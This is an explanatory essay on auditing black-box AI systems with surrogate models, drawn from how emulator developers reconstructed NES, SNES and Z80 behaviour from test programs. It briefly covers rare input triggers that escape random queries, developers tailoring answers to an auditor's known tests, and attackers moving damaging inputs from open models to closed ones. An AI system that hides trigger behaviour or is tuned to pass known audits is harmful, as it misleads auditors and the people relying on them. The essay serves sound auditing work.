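# Auditing black-box AI systems with surrogate models: what hardware emulation teaches about reconstructing behaviour from outputs

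## Emulators, surrogate models and audits

An emulator is software that reproduces the behaviour of a hardware system so that the system's programs can run on other machines. An emulator of the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a 1980s home games console, lets a laptop run the original code from a game cartridge. Emulator authors have to know what the console's chips do with every instruction and input, but for many chips nobody outside the manufacturer ever had a full description. They fill the gaps mostly by running small programs on the real machine and recording the results.

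People who audit artificial intelligence (AI) systems are often in a similar position, working with a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs they can observe but whose internal workings they cannot. One option is to build and examine a surrogate model, a second model that imitates the system's input-output behaviour. The central question is how much auditors can establish about a system from a copy built from its outputs. Emulator developers have worked on the hardware version of this question since the 1990s, and their wrong guesses tend to show up eventually as games that run incorrectly.

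The comparison is limited because an emulator is meant to replace its original, while an audit surrogate is meant to reveal faults in an original that stays in service. Emulator developers can therefore leave out some behaviour that auditors cannot ignore. near.sh's *State of Emulation II* (2007), by the developer of the Super Nintendo (SNES) emulator bsnes, concedes that some quirks would take months or years of research to reproduce and that no software would ever use them. In an audit, a quirk that almost no input triggers may be the most important thing to find.

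### Why the manual is not enough

The NES runs on a version of the MOS 6502 processor. Each instruction begins with a one-byte code, called an opcode, so there are 256 possible opcodes, of which the design defines 151. NESdev's *CPU unofficial opcodes* catalogues the other 105, which also have effects. Some are useful, some are unpredictable, some only use up time, and some halt the processor until a reset.

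These effects are a by-product of how the chip decodes instructions. It has about 130 decoding entries rather than one for each opcode. Each entry responds to a pattern of bits, and several can respond at once. The opcode AD (in hexadecimal notation) loads a value from memory into a register called A, and AE loads one into a register called X. The undefined opcode AF fits both patterns, so the processor loads both registers. The commercial game *Super Cars* uses a variant of this unplanned instruction. *Ninja Jajamaru-kun* runs an undefined opcode by accident when the player's ninja hits an enemy, because the program jumps into the middle of another instruction. An accurate emulator therefore has to handle all 256 codes, including the ones the manufacturer left out of its datasheet.

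Secrecy also causes gaps. NEC never published the instruction set of a custom chip it made for the company Seta, and refused to supply documentation on request, according to byuunews' *snes coprocessors future has arrived* (2012), also by the bsnes author. Another cause is hidden state, which is stored information that affects a system's later outputs but that no outsider can read directly. For instance, the Super Nintendo's video chips copy some of their settings into internal registers partway through drawing a line of the picture. near.sh's *Edge of Emulation* (2020) explains that programmers learned of these registers only by working backwards from games that displayed wrongly.

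An AI model has no manual of this kind. Its developer designs a training process, and that process produces the model's behaviour. The developer may publish a model card, a short document describing the model's purpose and test scores, but even the developer has no table of what the model does with each input.

### Compatibility and accuracy

NESdev's *Accuracy* distinguishes an emulator's compatibility from its accuracy. Compatibility is how well it reproduces the original console's output on a particular known program, and accuracy is how well it does so on an arbitrary unknown one. Its example is NESticle, a 1990s emulator that ran a wide selection of popular North American games without being very accurate. NESticle let programs write to video memory at any time, whereas the real console accepts such writes only while it is not drawing the picture. Commercial games already followed that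 rule, so players did not notice the difference. But some new games that hobbyists had tested only on permissive emulators would not run on a real NES.

Nobody can measure an emulator's accuracy directly, because that would mean checking it against every program that anyone could write. The NES developers relate this task to the halting problem, the problem of working out whether a given program will ever stop. For a machine with limited memory, an answer exists in principle, but computing it would take far too long. Developers instead use test ROMs, small programs that they run on both real hardware and an emulator to compare the results. Good results on test ROMs for obscure behaviour predict accuracy well, though not perfectly. The NES developers add that it would be easier to prove an emulator equivalent to the chip's netlist, the full list of its components and connections, but that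 proof requires knowledge of the chip's internals that outputs alone can't provide.

Two Super Nintendo games show how long an emulator's inaccuracy can go unnoticed. *Air Strike Patrol* changes the screen's brightness partway through a line to draw a shadow under the player's plane that marks where the bombs will land. Emulators drew each line at a single brightness, so the shadow was missing, but the game still seemed to play perfectly. In *Speedy Gonzales*, the problem appeared only in level 6-1, where a switch locked up every emulator until shortly before near.sh's *State of Emulation III* (2010) described the cause. The game's own code has a flaw that happens to do no harm on real hardware.

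Developers can also manipulate compatibility figures. If a game crashes because an emulator's timing is slightly off, the emulator's author can correct the timing or make the emulator recognise that game and run the processor faster for it. The bsnes author called the second method a game-specific hack and objected that it increases the number of working games without making the emulation more accurate. A similar problem arises in AI auditing, except that the party being audited makes the adjustment. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that a developer who knows the auditor's test cases can change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

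If a surrogate agrees with an AI system on a test set, the auditor has shown compatibility, but most conclusions an auditor would like to draw require accuracy.

### High-level and low-level emulation

Emulator authors also have to decide what to copy. Some Super Nintendo cartridges contain an extra processor that runs a fixed program and takes numbered commands from the game. In high-level emulation, the author works out what each command achieves and writes new code with the same effect. In the bsnes author's example, "command 7" becomes "calculate the distance of two objects in 3D space". In low-level emulation, the author emulates the processor itself and runs its original program, one addition or subtraction at a time.

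High-level emulation is fast and does not require extracting the chip's program. It loses timing, since the emulator does not count the steps in a calculation and usually treats every command as instantaneous. It also loses whatever the chip could do besides the commands that games send, so hobbyists cannot write their own programs for the chip. Low-level emulation keeps both, but the emulator's author needs the chip's program and has to understand its instruction set.

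PPSSPP, an emulator of Sony's PlayStation Portable, applies the high-level approach to an entire operating system. According to FreeBSD's package description, it simulates the operating system that games interact with, not the full hardware. This works because games cannot access certain components directly and must use the system's libraries. But there are many library calls, which makes 100% compatibility difficult to impossible, according to the description.

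A surrogate fitted to an AI system's outputs is a high-level emulation. It may reach the same answers in a quite different way, and it had no chance to learn behaviour that the queries never triggered. Low-level emulation corresponds to running the model's own parameters, and an auditor who can do that has much less need of a surrogate.

### What an audit tries to establish, and with what access

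*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an AI audit as a systematic evaluation of an AI system, its development and its behaviour against criteria fixed in advance. The criteria may come from a law, an industry standard or the developer's own claims. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test, before first use and every year after that, whether a tool's results differ by categories such as race or sex, and to publish a summary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system's properties. It proposes audits of the leading AI companies that involve both and cover the companies' security and decision-making as well as their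 models.

How much an auditor can learn depends on their access to the system. With query access, also known as black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With weight access, or white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's parameters (its weights) and its internal activity as it runs. Casper and colleagues also describe grey-box access, in which the auditor sees some internal information, such as the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words, and outside-the-box access, which covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that developers often restrict outside evaluators to queries, sometimes also letting them see the model's written reasoning.

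Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can learn from queries, though less than the titles of their papers suggest. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least query access, partly because auditors can attribute query results to the system itself, while evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. They accept that queries cannot show a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. Casper and colleagues hold that queries alone are too weak for a rigorous audit, because there are far too many possible inputs to test and the auditor's choice of inputs biases the result.

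An auditor who uses a surrogate gives up some of the advantage that Cen and Alur identify. A fault in the surrogate is evidence about the original only once the auditor sends the original the same input and sees the same fault.

The usual way to make a surrogate is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Researchers call it model extraction when someone reconstructs a model through its public interface, usually without the owner's consent. Both aim for fidelity, which measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the original's, not how often they are correct. If a loan-scoring model wrongly marks down applicants from one district, a faithful surrogate does too. A surrogate that scored them fairly would be better for lending but useless for auditing the original. Emulator developers likewise expect an accurate emulator to reproduce a game's known bugs.

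### Predicting, explaining and certifying

An auditor might want a surrogate for three different purposes, and a surrogate that is good enough for one may be worthless for another.

Prediction is the least demanding use of a surrogate. If a consumer group wants to know how a scoring model will treat next year's loan applicants, it needs a surrogate that closely matches the model on the kinds of people who apply. By this standard, which the emulator NESticle would have met, small errors do little harm, and large errors matter only in cases that arise. The group can check its surrogate by conformance testing, which means running a finite set of tests to see whether the real system behaves as the surrogate predicts.

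To explain why a system behaves as it does, the auditor needs a surrogate that people can read and evidence that its explanation also holds for the original. Matching outputs are not enough. Where income and postcode are correlated, a model that relies on income and a model that relies on postcode can give nearly identical scores, even if only one of them is lawful. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) train a transparent "mimic model" on a risk model's scores and a second transparent model on the actual outcomes of the people scored, then look for differences between the two. They acknowledge that any difference could have several explanations. For instance, the original may have seen few examples of some group, or may use information that the auditor lacks. Casper and colleagues are more critical of black-box explanation methods in general, which they say often fail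 to identify which features of an input cause the output. An explanation drawn from a surrogate is best treated as a hypothesis, which the auditor can then test on the original with targeted queries.

Certification, a finding that a system never does some particular thing, is the most demanding of the three. A single counterexample disproves it, so average fidelity matters very little. Casper and colleagues state that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system. The developer of bsnes had earlier made much the same point about console emulators, writing that a thousand people could play through every game ever released and still not show that an emulator was free of bugs. The practical worry is a trigger, a rare input condition under which a system behaves differently from usual. If one input in a million contains the trigger,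 an auditor who sends 10,000 random queries has about a 1% chance of encountering it. A surrogate trained on the answers will most likely have learned nothing about the trigger, though it may match the original on everything else.

Showing that a system misbehaves is much easier than showing that it doesn't, since one confirmed example is enough, so even a mediocre surrogate can be useful. Casper and colleagues describe how attackers already search for a damaging input on a model whose internals they can see, then try it on the closed model they are targeting. An auditor can do the same with a surrogate, then check on the original system whether the fault is real. To learn how often such methods miss a fault, researchers deliberately put known defects, called planted flaws, into a model and see whether an auditor finds them. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language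 model* (2026) reports a recent blinded test of this type on medical models.

A limited form of certification may still be possible. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026), a theoretical paper about design work, derives conditions under which a surrogate may replace an experiment. Under these conditions, every statistic behind the certificate must come from the experiment itself, and the surrogate's own confidence does not count as evidence. The certificate can cover only certain kinds of property, such as a ranking or a one-sided limit, and it must have an expiry date. That date may be close for AI systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or to the software around it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

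## Test programs that expose a chip's behaviour

Emulator developers worked out how most of the Super Nintendo behaves with roughly the access an auditor has when querying a model. The developer of the emulator bsnes, known online as byuu and later as Near, began this work in 2004. Over the next fifteen years, Near and several others brought almost every emulated chip very close to the real one. The exceptions were the two picture chips, because programs on the console could read the other chips' results but not the picture.

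### Fixing one game at a time

When Near started, emulator authors tested their work mainly by running games. If a game failed, they changed the emulator until it ran, without checking the change against a real console. near.sh calls this "whack-a-mole emulation". The change would turn out to be wrong and break other games, the fixes for those would break still more, and eventually a fix would break the first game again.

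The method lasted because, as with NESticle, the results satisfied most players. mGBA's *emulation accuracy* (2017) reports that many of them considered ZSNES, a wildly inaccurate emulator, good enough. According to byuu's *Why Accuracy Matters* (2011), most people play the same 10 to 20 games, so emulator authors gave those games extra attention. The strategy game *Der Langrisser* got much less attention. A fault that froze it, often hours into a scenario, was first reported in 1998 and remained in the most popular emulator thirteen years later.

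A working game is weak evidence that a fix is correct, because many different rules could make the same game work. Early versions of Near's own emulator, bsnes, had this problem. They drew each line of the picture all at once, whereas the console draws it pixel by pixel while the game may still be changing the settings. Near therefore had to choose one clock cycle at which to draw each line, and settled on cycle 512. Drawing two cycles earlier broke *Battle Blaze*, and drawing four cycles later broke another game (near.sh, 2007). Near had tuned the number by hand to keep as many games as possible working, and it did not correspond to anything in the hardware.

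The choice was more awkward for *Uniracers*, which writes to the memory that holds sprites (small movable images) while the console is drawing the screen. On real hardware the data always ends up at one particular address, but nobody knew why. Near asked the emulator's supporters what to do, then sent all such writes to that address in every game and openly called this a hack. By 2010 developers had found the actual behaviour, and Near could remove the hack.

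Near's usual policy was to change the emulator only after a test on real hardware. In *SPC700 instruction cycle breakdown*, a NESdev forum discussion archived in 2019, Near gave a rough estimate that guesses about how a chip "should" work are correct about 15% of the time. Near had also worked on a Game Boy emulator without the equipment to test the console, adding whatever seemed right, and the emulator ended up running fewer games correctly than at the start.

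### Running code at an exact cycle

Many of the faults came from timing. The Super Nintendo's master clock ticks about 21.5 million times a second. Each line of the picture normally takes 1,364 of these cycles, and a standard frame has 262 lines. Near wrote a code library that could wait for an exact cycle within a frame, run any chosen instructions there and examine the result. A test program could loop over a range of positions to find where the result changed.

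One simple use of a test program is to find out when a status flag changes. The console sets a particular bit when it reaches the gap between one line and the next. The program reads the bit at successive positions, two master cycles apart, until the value switches from 0 to 1. The timing document on the Super Famicom Development Wiki, written by a developer called Anomie, places the switch at dot 274 of each line, 1,096 master cycles after the line begins. By the document's convention, a read half a dot earlier still returns the old value. That is a difference of two master cycles, or slightly less than a ten-millionth of a second. A frame contains about 179,000 positions spaced that closely, so a program that tried one per frame, at 60 frames a second, could cover them all in about 50 minutes.

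Test results can be compared only if each run starts from the same state. Anomie credits Near with noticing that the console returns to a known timing position on reset, so a program with no button presses or other randomness gives the same results after every reset. Testers can then write a series of programs that differ only in how long they wait before checking for an event, and compare the results.

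A restart does not necessarily clear everything. Alyosha, an emulator programmer who replayed recorded button presses on a real console, found that *Super Mario Kart* retained the character selected in the previous run, even with the cartridge's battery removed and after the console had been switched off. Leaving the console plugged in seemed to be enough to preserve the data. Chatbot auditors have to watch for the same problem, because a new conversation is a clean start only if the system keeps no memory of earlier ones. If the system's answers involve random choices, the auditor also has to repeat each query to see how much they vary.

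Timed tests can also reveal hidden state. The console can copy a block of data while its main processor is halted, and the length of the halt depends on when it begins. Anomie's document gives the example of a three-byte copy. The console first waits between 2 and 8 cycles, until the number of cycles since reset is a multiple of 8. The copy takes 40 cycles. The console then waits at least 2 more cycles, until the length of the whole halt is a multiple of the processor's current cycle length, which is 6 in this example.

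| First wait | Copy | Final wait | Total halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 6 | 48 |
| 4 | 40 | 4 | 48 |
| 6 | 40 | 2 | 48 |
| 8 | 40 | 6 | 54 |

Each row begins two cycles earlier than the one above it. The copy takes 48 cycles from three of the four starting points, so a tester who tried only one would probably conclude that it always does. The difference comes from a count of cycles since reset, which testers can infer from the pattern without reading it directly.

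### Testing every input or choosing some

For a few functions, a tester can try every possible input. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible input pairs. At 1,000 pairs a second, a test program would try them all in just over a minute, and an emulator that matched every answer could not be wrong about any product. Two 16-bit numbers give about 4.3 billion pairs, which would take the same program about 50 days. A scoring model that takes 32 yes-or-no answers about an applicant also has about 4.3 billion possible inputs.

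The small multiplier's intermediate values need testing as well as its products. On the Super Nintendo, the product is ready eight processor cycles after the program supplies the second number, and a program that reads it sooner gets an unfinished value. Checking every pair of numbers at each of the eight cycles takes 524,288 readings, which is still manageable. According to Anomie's document, Near used carefully timed experiments to identify the circuit's method as Booth's algorithm, a standard procedure that works through one of the numbers bit by bit, here at one bit per cycle. An emulator that follows the same procedure can calculate the unfinished values instead of storing them in a table. If the identification is right, its developer can then check the emulator with far fewer tests.

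Testing every case stops being practical if a program starts a second multiplication before the first has finished, because the earlier numbers might then affect the later result. Each multiplication has 65,536 possible pairs of numbers, so two overlapping ones have 4.3 billion combinations again, even before anyone varies the delay between them. Anomie's document lists the result of such an overlap as unknown. SNESdev Wiki's *Emulator tests* links to unfinished test programs for a related case, in which writing the second number twice in quick succession produces a wrong answer that emulators do not reproduce.

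When there are too many cases to test them all, testers usually start from a suspected fault and design programs around it, so they find only the faults they have thought to look for. Near once spent two weeks testing a detail of interrupts, the signals that make a processor leave its current task to deal with an event. During certain very short instructions, an interrupt turns an idle cycle into a read from memory, which can add two clock cycles. The tests identified the affected instructions and confirmed that the read happens.

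### Reading the sound chip's output

The sound chip was easier to reconstruct because programs could read its recent output from memory. To produce an echo, the chip writes that output to an area called the echo buffer, then mixes it back in later. By combining this access with code timed to the exact cycle on the neighbouring sound processor, a developer known as blargg could compare the samples that went into the chip with the numbers that came out. By 2010, near.sh described the resulting emulation as identical to the hardware in every bit, except that the emulator cut the sound instantly when a program muted it, while the real chip fades out very quickly.

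The echo buffer later helped to settle an argument about a different part of the console. The main processor and the sound processor exchange data through four one-byte ports. In higan, as Near had renamed the emulator, the main processor read these ports as if they were four bytes of the sound processor's memory. In the sound-processor discussion, a developer called AWJ argued that the hardware could not work that way and proposed a test:

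1. The sound processor writes four distinctive bytes to the ports.
2. The program positions the echo buffer so that it spills over the memory addresses behind the ports.
3. The sound chip plays a sample with echo, which overwrites those addresses repeatedly.
4. The main processor reads the ports in a loop and displays the values.

If higan was right, the displayed values would keep changing. If the ports had separate storage, the original four bytes would stay on the screen. Another developer, Revenant, wrote the program and ran it on a real console, and the bytes stayed. Near then gave the ports separate storage in higan. The test settled the question because the two explanations predicted different outputs. Playing more games would have been a much slower way to tell them apart, since game developers had no reason to place the echo buffer there.

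A question in the same discussion that was harder to settle was the order of steps in several of the sound processor's instructions. A developer called Overload had connected a logic analyser, an instrument that records electrical signals, to the processor's pins, and the resulting table differed from higan's order. Higan's version came mostly from a test ROM by blargg that had covered every instruction it could, but Near had lost the program and nobody else seemed to have a copy. Some instructions appeared to read the same address twice in a row. The logic analyser recorded both reads but could not show which value the processor used.

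A test program can distinguish the two reads only if the value changes between them. The developers discussed starting an instruction so that a timer would tick between the reads. If the address holds ordinary memory that nothing else is changing, both versions produce the same result, and an emulator author can pick either.

### The picture chips

The Super Nintendo's two picture chips send finished pixels to the television through an analogue connector. No program on the console can read those pixels back, so the chips have no equivalent of the echo buffer. Near wrote on near.sh in 2020 that the only direct feedback is a pair of warnings, one for too many sprites on a line and one for too many pieces of sprites. The main processor also cannot read video memory while the chips are drawing.

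Developers did find a way to observe some of what the picture chips do while drawing. The memory for sprites and colours stays accessible during this time, but the chips control the address, so a program that reads or writes then reaches whichever location the chips are using.

They also reasoned from the amount of data the chips could fetch. Anomie's document, which labels this part mostly conjecture, allows 340 memory accesses per line. Drawing 32 background tiles, at up to 8 accesses each, takes 256. Fetching sprites for the next line takes 68, and preparing that line's first two tiles takes 16. These add up to exactly 340, which supports the account but doesn't confirm the order of the accesses, since any order would give the same total. Near (2019), in *State of Emulation V*, reported that an analysis of memory bandwidth, together with more test ROMs, had produced timings that should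 be very close to the hardware's. Two months later, Near wrote that mid-line effects could still start or finish a few cycles early or late.

The remaining uncertainty came from hidden registers, called latches, in which the chips keep copies of some settings. Programs can write to 52 picture registers and read 12, but nobody knew how many latches there were. If a game changes a setting after the chip has copied it, the change may have no effect until later. Emulator developers therefore need to know which settings the chip copies and on which cycle.

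*Full Throttle Racing* changes the horizontal scroll position of a background between roughly cycles 40 and 80 of a line to slide some text into view. An emulator displays the text correctly only if it has already copied the lowest three bits of the old position, which control shifts of up to seven pixels. Near concluded that the chip copies those bits before cycle 40, but any earlier cycle would fit this game equally well. Choosing cycle 0 might break a different game, and Near considered it impractical to retest a library of more than 3,500 titles after each guess.

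Near explained the difficulty with two equations. In 3x + 7 = 22, x can only be 5. If x were the cycle on which the chip copies a setting, one observation would settle it. But in

2x + y = 120,

x could be 30 and y 60, or x could be 10 and y 100, or x could be 20 and y 80. If both must be whole numbers that are not negative, there are 61 solutions. A second observation that combined the unknowns differently, such as x + y = 90, would leave only x = 30 and y = 60. The trouble is that the picture depends on hundreds of variables at once, including four background layers, 128 sprites and several kinds of colour blending. Near judged that the combinations that would draw a correct-looking line were practically infinite, and that guessing from games would never lead to a perfect emulator.

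AI auditors can face a similar problem. If a lending system returns only "approve" or "refuse", many combinations of weights and cut-offs could produce the same decisions, and the auditor would find them harder to tell apart than if the system returned a numerical score.

Near mostly proposed collecting more output. One idea was to write test ROMs that change a setting on a different cycle in each line, then compare the console's picture with the emulator's. The console's signal is analogue, so the two images never match exactly and a person has to judge the result. Near thought that some operations, such as choosing which sprites to draw, might need millions of tests, far too many to check by eye. A custom circuit board could automate the tests by running the chips under a computer's control and recording the signals on their pins at every cycle, but the latches would still not be directly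 visible. *snes ppu docs* records that developers have since traced both chips' circuits from photographs of the silicon.

### Test suites and their limits

Developers can rerun a test ROM whenever they change an emulator to check whether the change has broken something that used to work. This is called regression testing. The NESdev Wiki lists dozens of test ROMs for the older NES, grouped into tests of the processor, picture, sound, cartridge hardware and controllers. One measures the timing of every processor instruction, including the undefined ones, except 8 branch and 12 halt instructions.

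The wiki also describes how to automate these tests. The developer records the button presses needed to work through a test, takes screenshots of the results and stores a hash of each one, a short number calculated from the image. After every change, the emulator replays the button presses at high speed and compares the new hashes with the old. This would have exposed much of the whack-a-mole cycle early, because a fix for one game would have triggered warnings about the others. But a matching hash means only that the emulator still draws what it drew before, so the test will also pass if the original screenshot was wrong.

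A test can also mislead because of the reference it uses. The wiki recommends a program called nestest for new processor emulators, and developers compare their results with a log from another emulator, Nintendulator. The test's author chose Nintendulator because its emulated processor had been verified, apart from some details of its state at power-on. An older program, NEStress, includes tests that a real console is supposed to fail.

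A Super Nintendo multiplication test caused similar confusion. *SNES mul div timing* (Evan G, 2017) reports that higan appeared to fail the test, but a real console produced the same result, so the fault was in the test. A later, smaller model of the console then gave a different result. Consoles of the same model can also differ slightly, for instance in clock speed. Testers therefore need to run each test on the original hardware and note which version they used.

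A valid test may still cover very little. Nintendo wrote its own test program for the Super Nintendo to find out whether a console was broken beyond repair. Some emulator developers treated a pass as a major achievement, but *Why Accuracy Matters* regards it as a minimum requirement. More demanding tests still exposed large errors much later. Vitor Vilela's speed tests for the SA-1, an extra processor in some cartridges, showed that emulators' timings were badly off when the SA-1 and the main console competed for the same memory. Near then brought the timings to about 99% accuracy, which reduced emulation speed by roughly 20%.

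Running every known game correctly doesn't guarantee that an emulator is accurate either. In 2007, after testers had tried every commercial Super Nintendo game, Near announced that bsnes had no known bugs. The missing shadow in *Air Strike Patrol* and the lock-up in *Speedy Gonzales* were discovered later. Another error survived more than a decade, partly because emulator authors had copied it from one another. *PPU BGnHOFS latching behavior is emulated wrong everywhere*, another archived NESdev discussion, traces it to 2005, when someone noticed that part of the picture in *Theme Park* was three pixels out of place.

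The fault involved the registers that scroll backgrounds sideways. A game sets a scroll position by writing two bytes in succession to the same register. Anomie proposed that when the chip combines the bytes, it takes the lowest three bits from the register's own previous value. This rule fixed *Theme Park*, and at least six emulators adopted it. Much later, a hobbyist's version of *Pac-Man* ran correctly on a console, but its title screen shook badly in emulators. The game was alternating its writes between registers instead of writing both bytes to one register before moving to the next.

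Near removed the special rule, which fixed *Pac-Man*, and saw no problem in *Theme Park*, but AWJ showed that the three-pixel error had returned. AWJ proposed a second hidden latch, shared by all the horizontal scroll registers, that supplies the lowest three bits, and this worked for both games. Near confirmed the correct *Theme Park* picture on a real console and adopted the new rule. Near still wanted a dedicated test ROM, pointing out that the original mistake had spread because nobody had verified Anomie's finding.

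All three rules give identical results when a game writes both bytes to one register in the usual order. Near estimated that at least 99.9% of games always do, so testing thousands more games would have done almost nothing to distinguish the rules. Similarly, an auditor with several surrogates that match a system equally well on ordinary inputs will learn more by finding inputs on which the surrogates disagree and testing the original system on those.

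## Inferring a register that no program can read

The shared latch that AWJ proposed for the Super Nintendo's picture chip was a guess about hidden state that happened to fit two games. Developers went further with the Z80, an 8-bit processor in the ZX Spectrum and many other 1980s home computers. They worked out how a hidden 16-bit register behaves, although only two of its bits are visible to programs.

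Traces of the register appear in the flag register, F, whose eight bits record facts about recent results, such as whether the last one was zero. Counting from 0 at the right, bits 3 and 5 of F have no official meaning. They usually copy bits 3 and 5 of the latest result, but a few instructions set them to something else. *The Z80 microprocessor* mentions the games *Sabre Wulf* and *Ghosts'n Goblins* as software that is sensitive to this.

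### Counting down to a hidden value

One odd case is BIT n,(HL), an instruction that tests one bit of a byte in memory. Young (2005), in *The Undocumented Z80 Documented*, reported that it fills flags 3 and 5 from "some sort of internal register". Young knew of three kinds of instruction that changed this register, believed that most others did not, and asked readers for help.

*MEMPTR, esoteric register of the ZiLOG Z80 CPU*, by Boo-boo, gave a fuller answer the next year. The register, which emulator authors call MEMPTR, is 16 bits wide and mostly handles memory addresses. The instruction BIT n,(HL) copies the register's bit 11 into flag 3 and its bit 13 into flag 5. A single reading of those two bits leaves 16,384 possible values for the register, and earlier attempts to work out its rules from the two bits had failed.

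The solution depended on an instruction called CPD, which compares a byte in memory with register A and then moves to the address below. Boo-boo and Vladimir Kladov found that CPD also lowers MEMPTR by one. If a program keeps running CPD, the subtraction eventually borrows from bit 13, just as subtracting 1 from 1,000 changes the thousands digit. Counting the steps before the borrow gives the original value of the lower bits.

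Suppose MEMPTR contains 0x2005, where 0x marks a hexadecimal number and each digit after it stands for four bits. Bit 13 is 1 and bit 11 is 0. Five CPD instructions bring the value down to 0x2000 without changing either visible bit. The sixth brings it to 0x1FFF, so bit 13 drops to 0 and bit 11 rises to 1. In general, if bit 13 starts as b and first changes on step n, the low 14 bits are equal to

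8,192b + n − 1.

Here that gives 8,192 + 6 − 1 = 8,197, which is 0x2005. The count never takes more than 8,192 steps. Bit 11 changes more often and can be used to check the low 12 bits.

The developers also needed a known starting value. They assumed that instructions with indexed addressing, which add an offset to an address in an index register, always load MEMPTR the same way. A tester can use such an instruction to load what should be 0x2005 and check that bit 13 drops on the sixth CPD. Once several starting values have given the right counts, the tester can run any other instruction and measure what it leaves in MEMPTR.

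Repeating CPD in a loop can spoil the measurement, because most jumps overwrite MEMPTR with their target address. The JP instruction usually does this even if its condition fails and it doesn't jump, while the shorter JR does it only when it jumps. Interrupts also overwrite MEMPTR, as does CPDR, the self-repeating version of CPD, each time it repeats. The tester can loop with the form of JP that takes its target from a register pair, which doesn't change MEMPTR, or avoid a loop by writing out the CPD instructions one after another.

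Boo-boo and Kladov used this method to produce a rule for each instruction that changes MEMPTR. Some of the rules would have been hard to guess. For instance, when a program stores register A at a fixed address, the low byte of MEMPTR comes from the address plus one, but the high byte is a copy of A.

The new rules also corrected Young's partial list. For 16-bit addition to the register pair HL, Young took the two flags from the high byte of HL before the addition. According to Boo-boo, MEMPTR becomes the old value of HL plus one. The two rules give different flags only when adding one carries into bit 11, which happens for 32 of the 65,536 possible values of HL. For 0x27FF, for example, Young's rule sets flag 3 to 0 and Boo-boo's sets it to 1. A tester trying 100 random values would have had only about a 5% chance of noticing the difference.

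### The two bits that stay hidden

The countdown cannot recover bits 14 and 15. Four starting values produce exactly the same flags:

| CPD steps | Possible values of MEMPTR | Bit 13 | Bit 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0x2005, 0x6005, 0xA005, 0xE005 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0x2000, 0x6000, 0xA000, 0xE000 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0x1FFF, 0x5FFF, 0x9FFF, 0xDFFF | 0 | 1 |

Continuing the count does not help, because a borrow affects only higher bits, so the top two never affect the 14 below them. Every rule on Boo-boo's list either replaces the contents of MEMPTR or changes them by one. If the list is complete and there is no other leak, every possible program would behave the same on an emulator that stored only 14 bits as on one that stored all 16. The four values in each row are observationally equivalent, which means no sequence of inputs can distinguish them. Computer scientists have a general theory of which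 states tests can distinguish.

A program can't use jumps as another way to see the top bits of the hidden register pair. *Down to the silicon* (2014), which traces the Z80's registers from photographs of the chip, confirms that the pair exists, under the name WZ. The processor reads a jump's target one byte at a time and keeps the bytes in WZ until it has both. A jump therefore uses all 16 bits, and a program can tell where it landed. But loading the target overwrites the earlier contents of WZ, so the jump reveals only the address that the programmer supplied.

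That makes it likely that the top two bits follow the same rules as the rest, but software still can't read an old value. To see all 16 bits, researchers have to look inside the chip or simulate it. *Z80 CPU bug* describes a special kind of reset that can leave a wrong address in WZ, and suggests studying it in Visual Z80 Remix, a simulator of the chip's circuits.

The Z80 also has internal differences that no program can detect. It has two copies of several registers, and the instructions that appear to swap their contents swap their names instead. The circuits that track the names have no reset, so which physical register gets which name at power-on is unpredictable. *Down to the silicon* notes that this doesn't matter, since there is no way to tell.

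Differences of this kind can still matter in an audit. For example, an auditor cannot tell from queries whether a lending system stores applicants' postcodes if the stored postcodes never affect an answer.

### An effect of the previous instruction

Developers had suspected that MEMPTR existed, but the next piece of hidden state was more of a surprise. The SCF instruction sets the carry flag to 1, and CCF reverses it. Both also change flags 3 and 5, and for years developers reported conflicting rules for these changes. According to Scratchpad, a wiki with technical notes on the Z80, Ian Greenway found that the two flags were copies of bits 3 and 5 of register A. Stuart Brady found that on a Zilog chip each flag became 1 if either its old value or the matching bit of A was 1.

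In 2012, Patrik Rak discovered that the result depends on whether the instruction just before had modified the flags. As redcode (2022), in *Z80 XCF Flavor*, sets out, the new flags are bits 5 and 3 of

(Q XOR F) OR A.

XOR gives 1 if two bits differ, and OR gives 1 if at least one of them is 1. Q is a set of latches in which the processor assembles new flag values. After an instruction that calculates flags, Q equals the new F, so Q XOR F is 0 and only A is left, as Greenway found. After any other instruction, Q is 0, which leaves F OR A, as Brady found.

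| Old flag | Bit in A | New flag if the previous instruction changed the flags | New flag if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two rules differ only in the third row, and an obvious test program would miss the dependence on Q. The convenient way to set up A and F is POP AF, which loads both from memory. This changes F but doesn't calculate any flags, so Q is 0 afterwards. A program could load all 65,536 combinations of A and F this way and run SCF after each, but the results would give no sign of Q, because the test covers every value of the inputs its author knew about and only one value of Q.

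There had been clues in 2008. In a newsgroup discussion started by andy, *Some interesting (For some people) facts about ZX81*, a developer called Woodster noticed that the flags were simply copied from A when SCF and CCF ran as a pair. That fits Rak's rule, because the first instruction of the pair changes the flags. Andy's test passed when a debugger ran it one step at a time but failed at full speed. A debugger runs its own instructions between the program's, so it may have disturbed the state andy was trying to measure. The same year, hap pointed out in *z80.c*, a bug report for the emulator MAME, that the emulator's SCF and CCF flags were wrong and that even ZEXALL, a widely used Z80 test program, did not catch the error.

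According to CPCWiki's *Z80*, emulators can reproduce Q with one extra bit that records whether the last instruction calculated new flags. This rule later needed an addition. In the notes to *Zilog Z80 CPU Emulator*, redcode credits Tony Brewer with discovering that two prefix codes, which modify the instruction after them, also affect SCF and CCF.

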